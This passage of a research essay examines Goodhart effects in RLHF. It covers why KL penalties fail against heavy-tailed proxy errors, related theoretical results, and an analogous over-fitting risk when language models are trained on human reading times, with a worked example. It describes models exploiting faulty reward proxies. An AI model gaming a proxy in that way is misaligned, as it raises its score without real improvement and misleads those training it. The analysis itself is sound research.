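Most developers who train models on human feedback still use a KL penalty, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this is to be expected because the penalty limits how far a model can follow a faulty proxy but doesn't correct the proxy.

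*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the original model has a probability of 1/t² of writing a response that the proxy overrates by more than t points. A trained model could raise that probability to 10/t and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 10 points or more, since it would gain over t points in a fraction 10/t of cases, but its responses would be no better on average. The KL divergence would be about 0.08 nats for t = 1,000 and only 0.00015 nats for t = 1,000,000, so the penalty would be almost zero.

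Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. They searched for text that one of the models would overrate, but the best they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty keeps raising true quality. True quality still fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which Kwa and colleagues think happened because the errors were not independent of it.

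*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that the tails determine whether over-optimising is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi later added a case in which the error depends on the goal and has heavy tails, and optimising the proxy drives the goal to its lowest possible value. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster in their example when the tails are lighter, so the dependence matters as well as the tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which limits how much a model can gain from extremely rare outputs with high scores.

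The reading-time reward can't fail in quite this way, because it can never exceed zero and, as Kwa and colleagues point out, a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. But the drift penalty has a similar weakness, because it weights each word by its original probability. Suppose training lowers the probability of a critical word from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 10¹⁵, roughly the change that the garden-path results might require. The KL divergence in that context is only about 0.0015 nats. Even at the strongest setting that Kiegeland and colleagues used, the penalty would hardly discourage this change, because it would be less than 1 squared millisecond, while correcting a prediction that was 195 milliseconds too short would reduce the word's squared error by about 38,000 squared milliseconds.

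### Have reading-time studies trained long enough to see a decline?

Kiegeland and colleagues updated their models 2,500 times, and the best fit usually came near the end, so this proxy had barely peaked. Longer training would show when overfitting starts to reduce the fit to new sentences, but not when the model's probabilities start to move away from readers', which can happen while the fit is still improving.

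In the earlier example, "She poured retsina into glasses", readers' surprisals for the five words are 4, 8, 14, 2 and 7 bits. Readers spend 200 milliseconds on each word, plus 4 milliseconds per bit of its own surprisal and 2 per bit of the preceding word's. Suppose a model starts with the same surprisals except for "retsina", to which it gives 10 bits. A regression on each word's own surprisal then underestimates the reading times of both "retsina" and "into" by about 16 milliseconds, so training raises the model's surprisal for both words, even though its surprisal for "into" already matched readers'.

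| Surprisal of "retsina" (bits) | Surprisal of "into" (bits) | Average squared error of predicted times | Average squared distance from readers' surprisals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 168 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 4 | 65 | 1.6 |
| 14 | 6 | 12 | 3.2 |
| 13.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 4.9 |

The first three rows leave the other words unchanged. The last row shows the closest that any model with perfect predictions can come to the readers, which is further away than the untrained model was. If we looked only at the prediction error, training would seem to improve the model at every step.

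To detect such a turning point, researchers need a measure of true quality that doesn't depend on reading speed. Cloze responses would work for fairly probable words. For improbable ones, researchers could ask people which of two continuations is more likely and check whether the model's ranking matches theirs more often as training proceeds. Perplexity would be unsuitable because even a model that matched a reader's probabilities would probably predict text worse than GPT-2.

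For a complete comparison, researchers would need an artificial reader to play the role of Gao and colleagues' gold reward model. They could then measure the trained model's distance from this reader at every checkpoint, continue training well past the point of best fit, and repeat the experiment with different amounts of reading data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model leaves out any mismatch between people's recorded judgements and what they want. An artificial reader would similarly leave out any way human reading departs from surprisal theory, unless researchers built it in.
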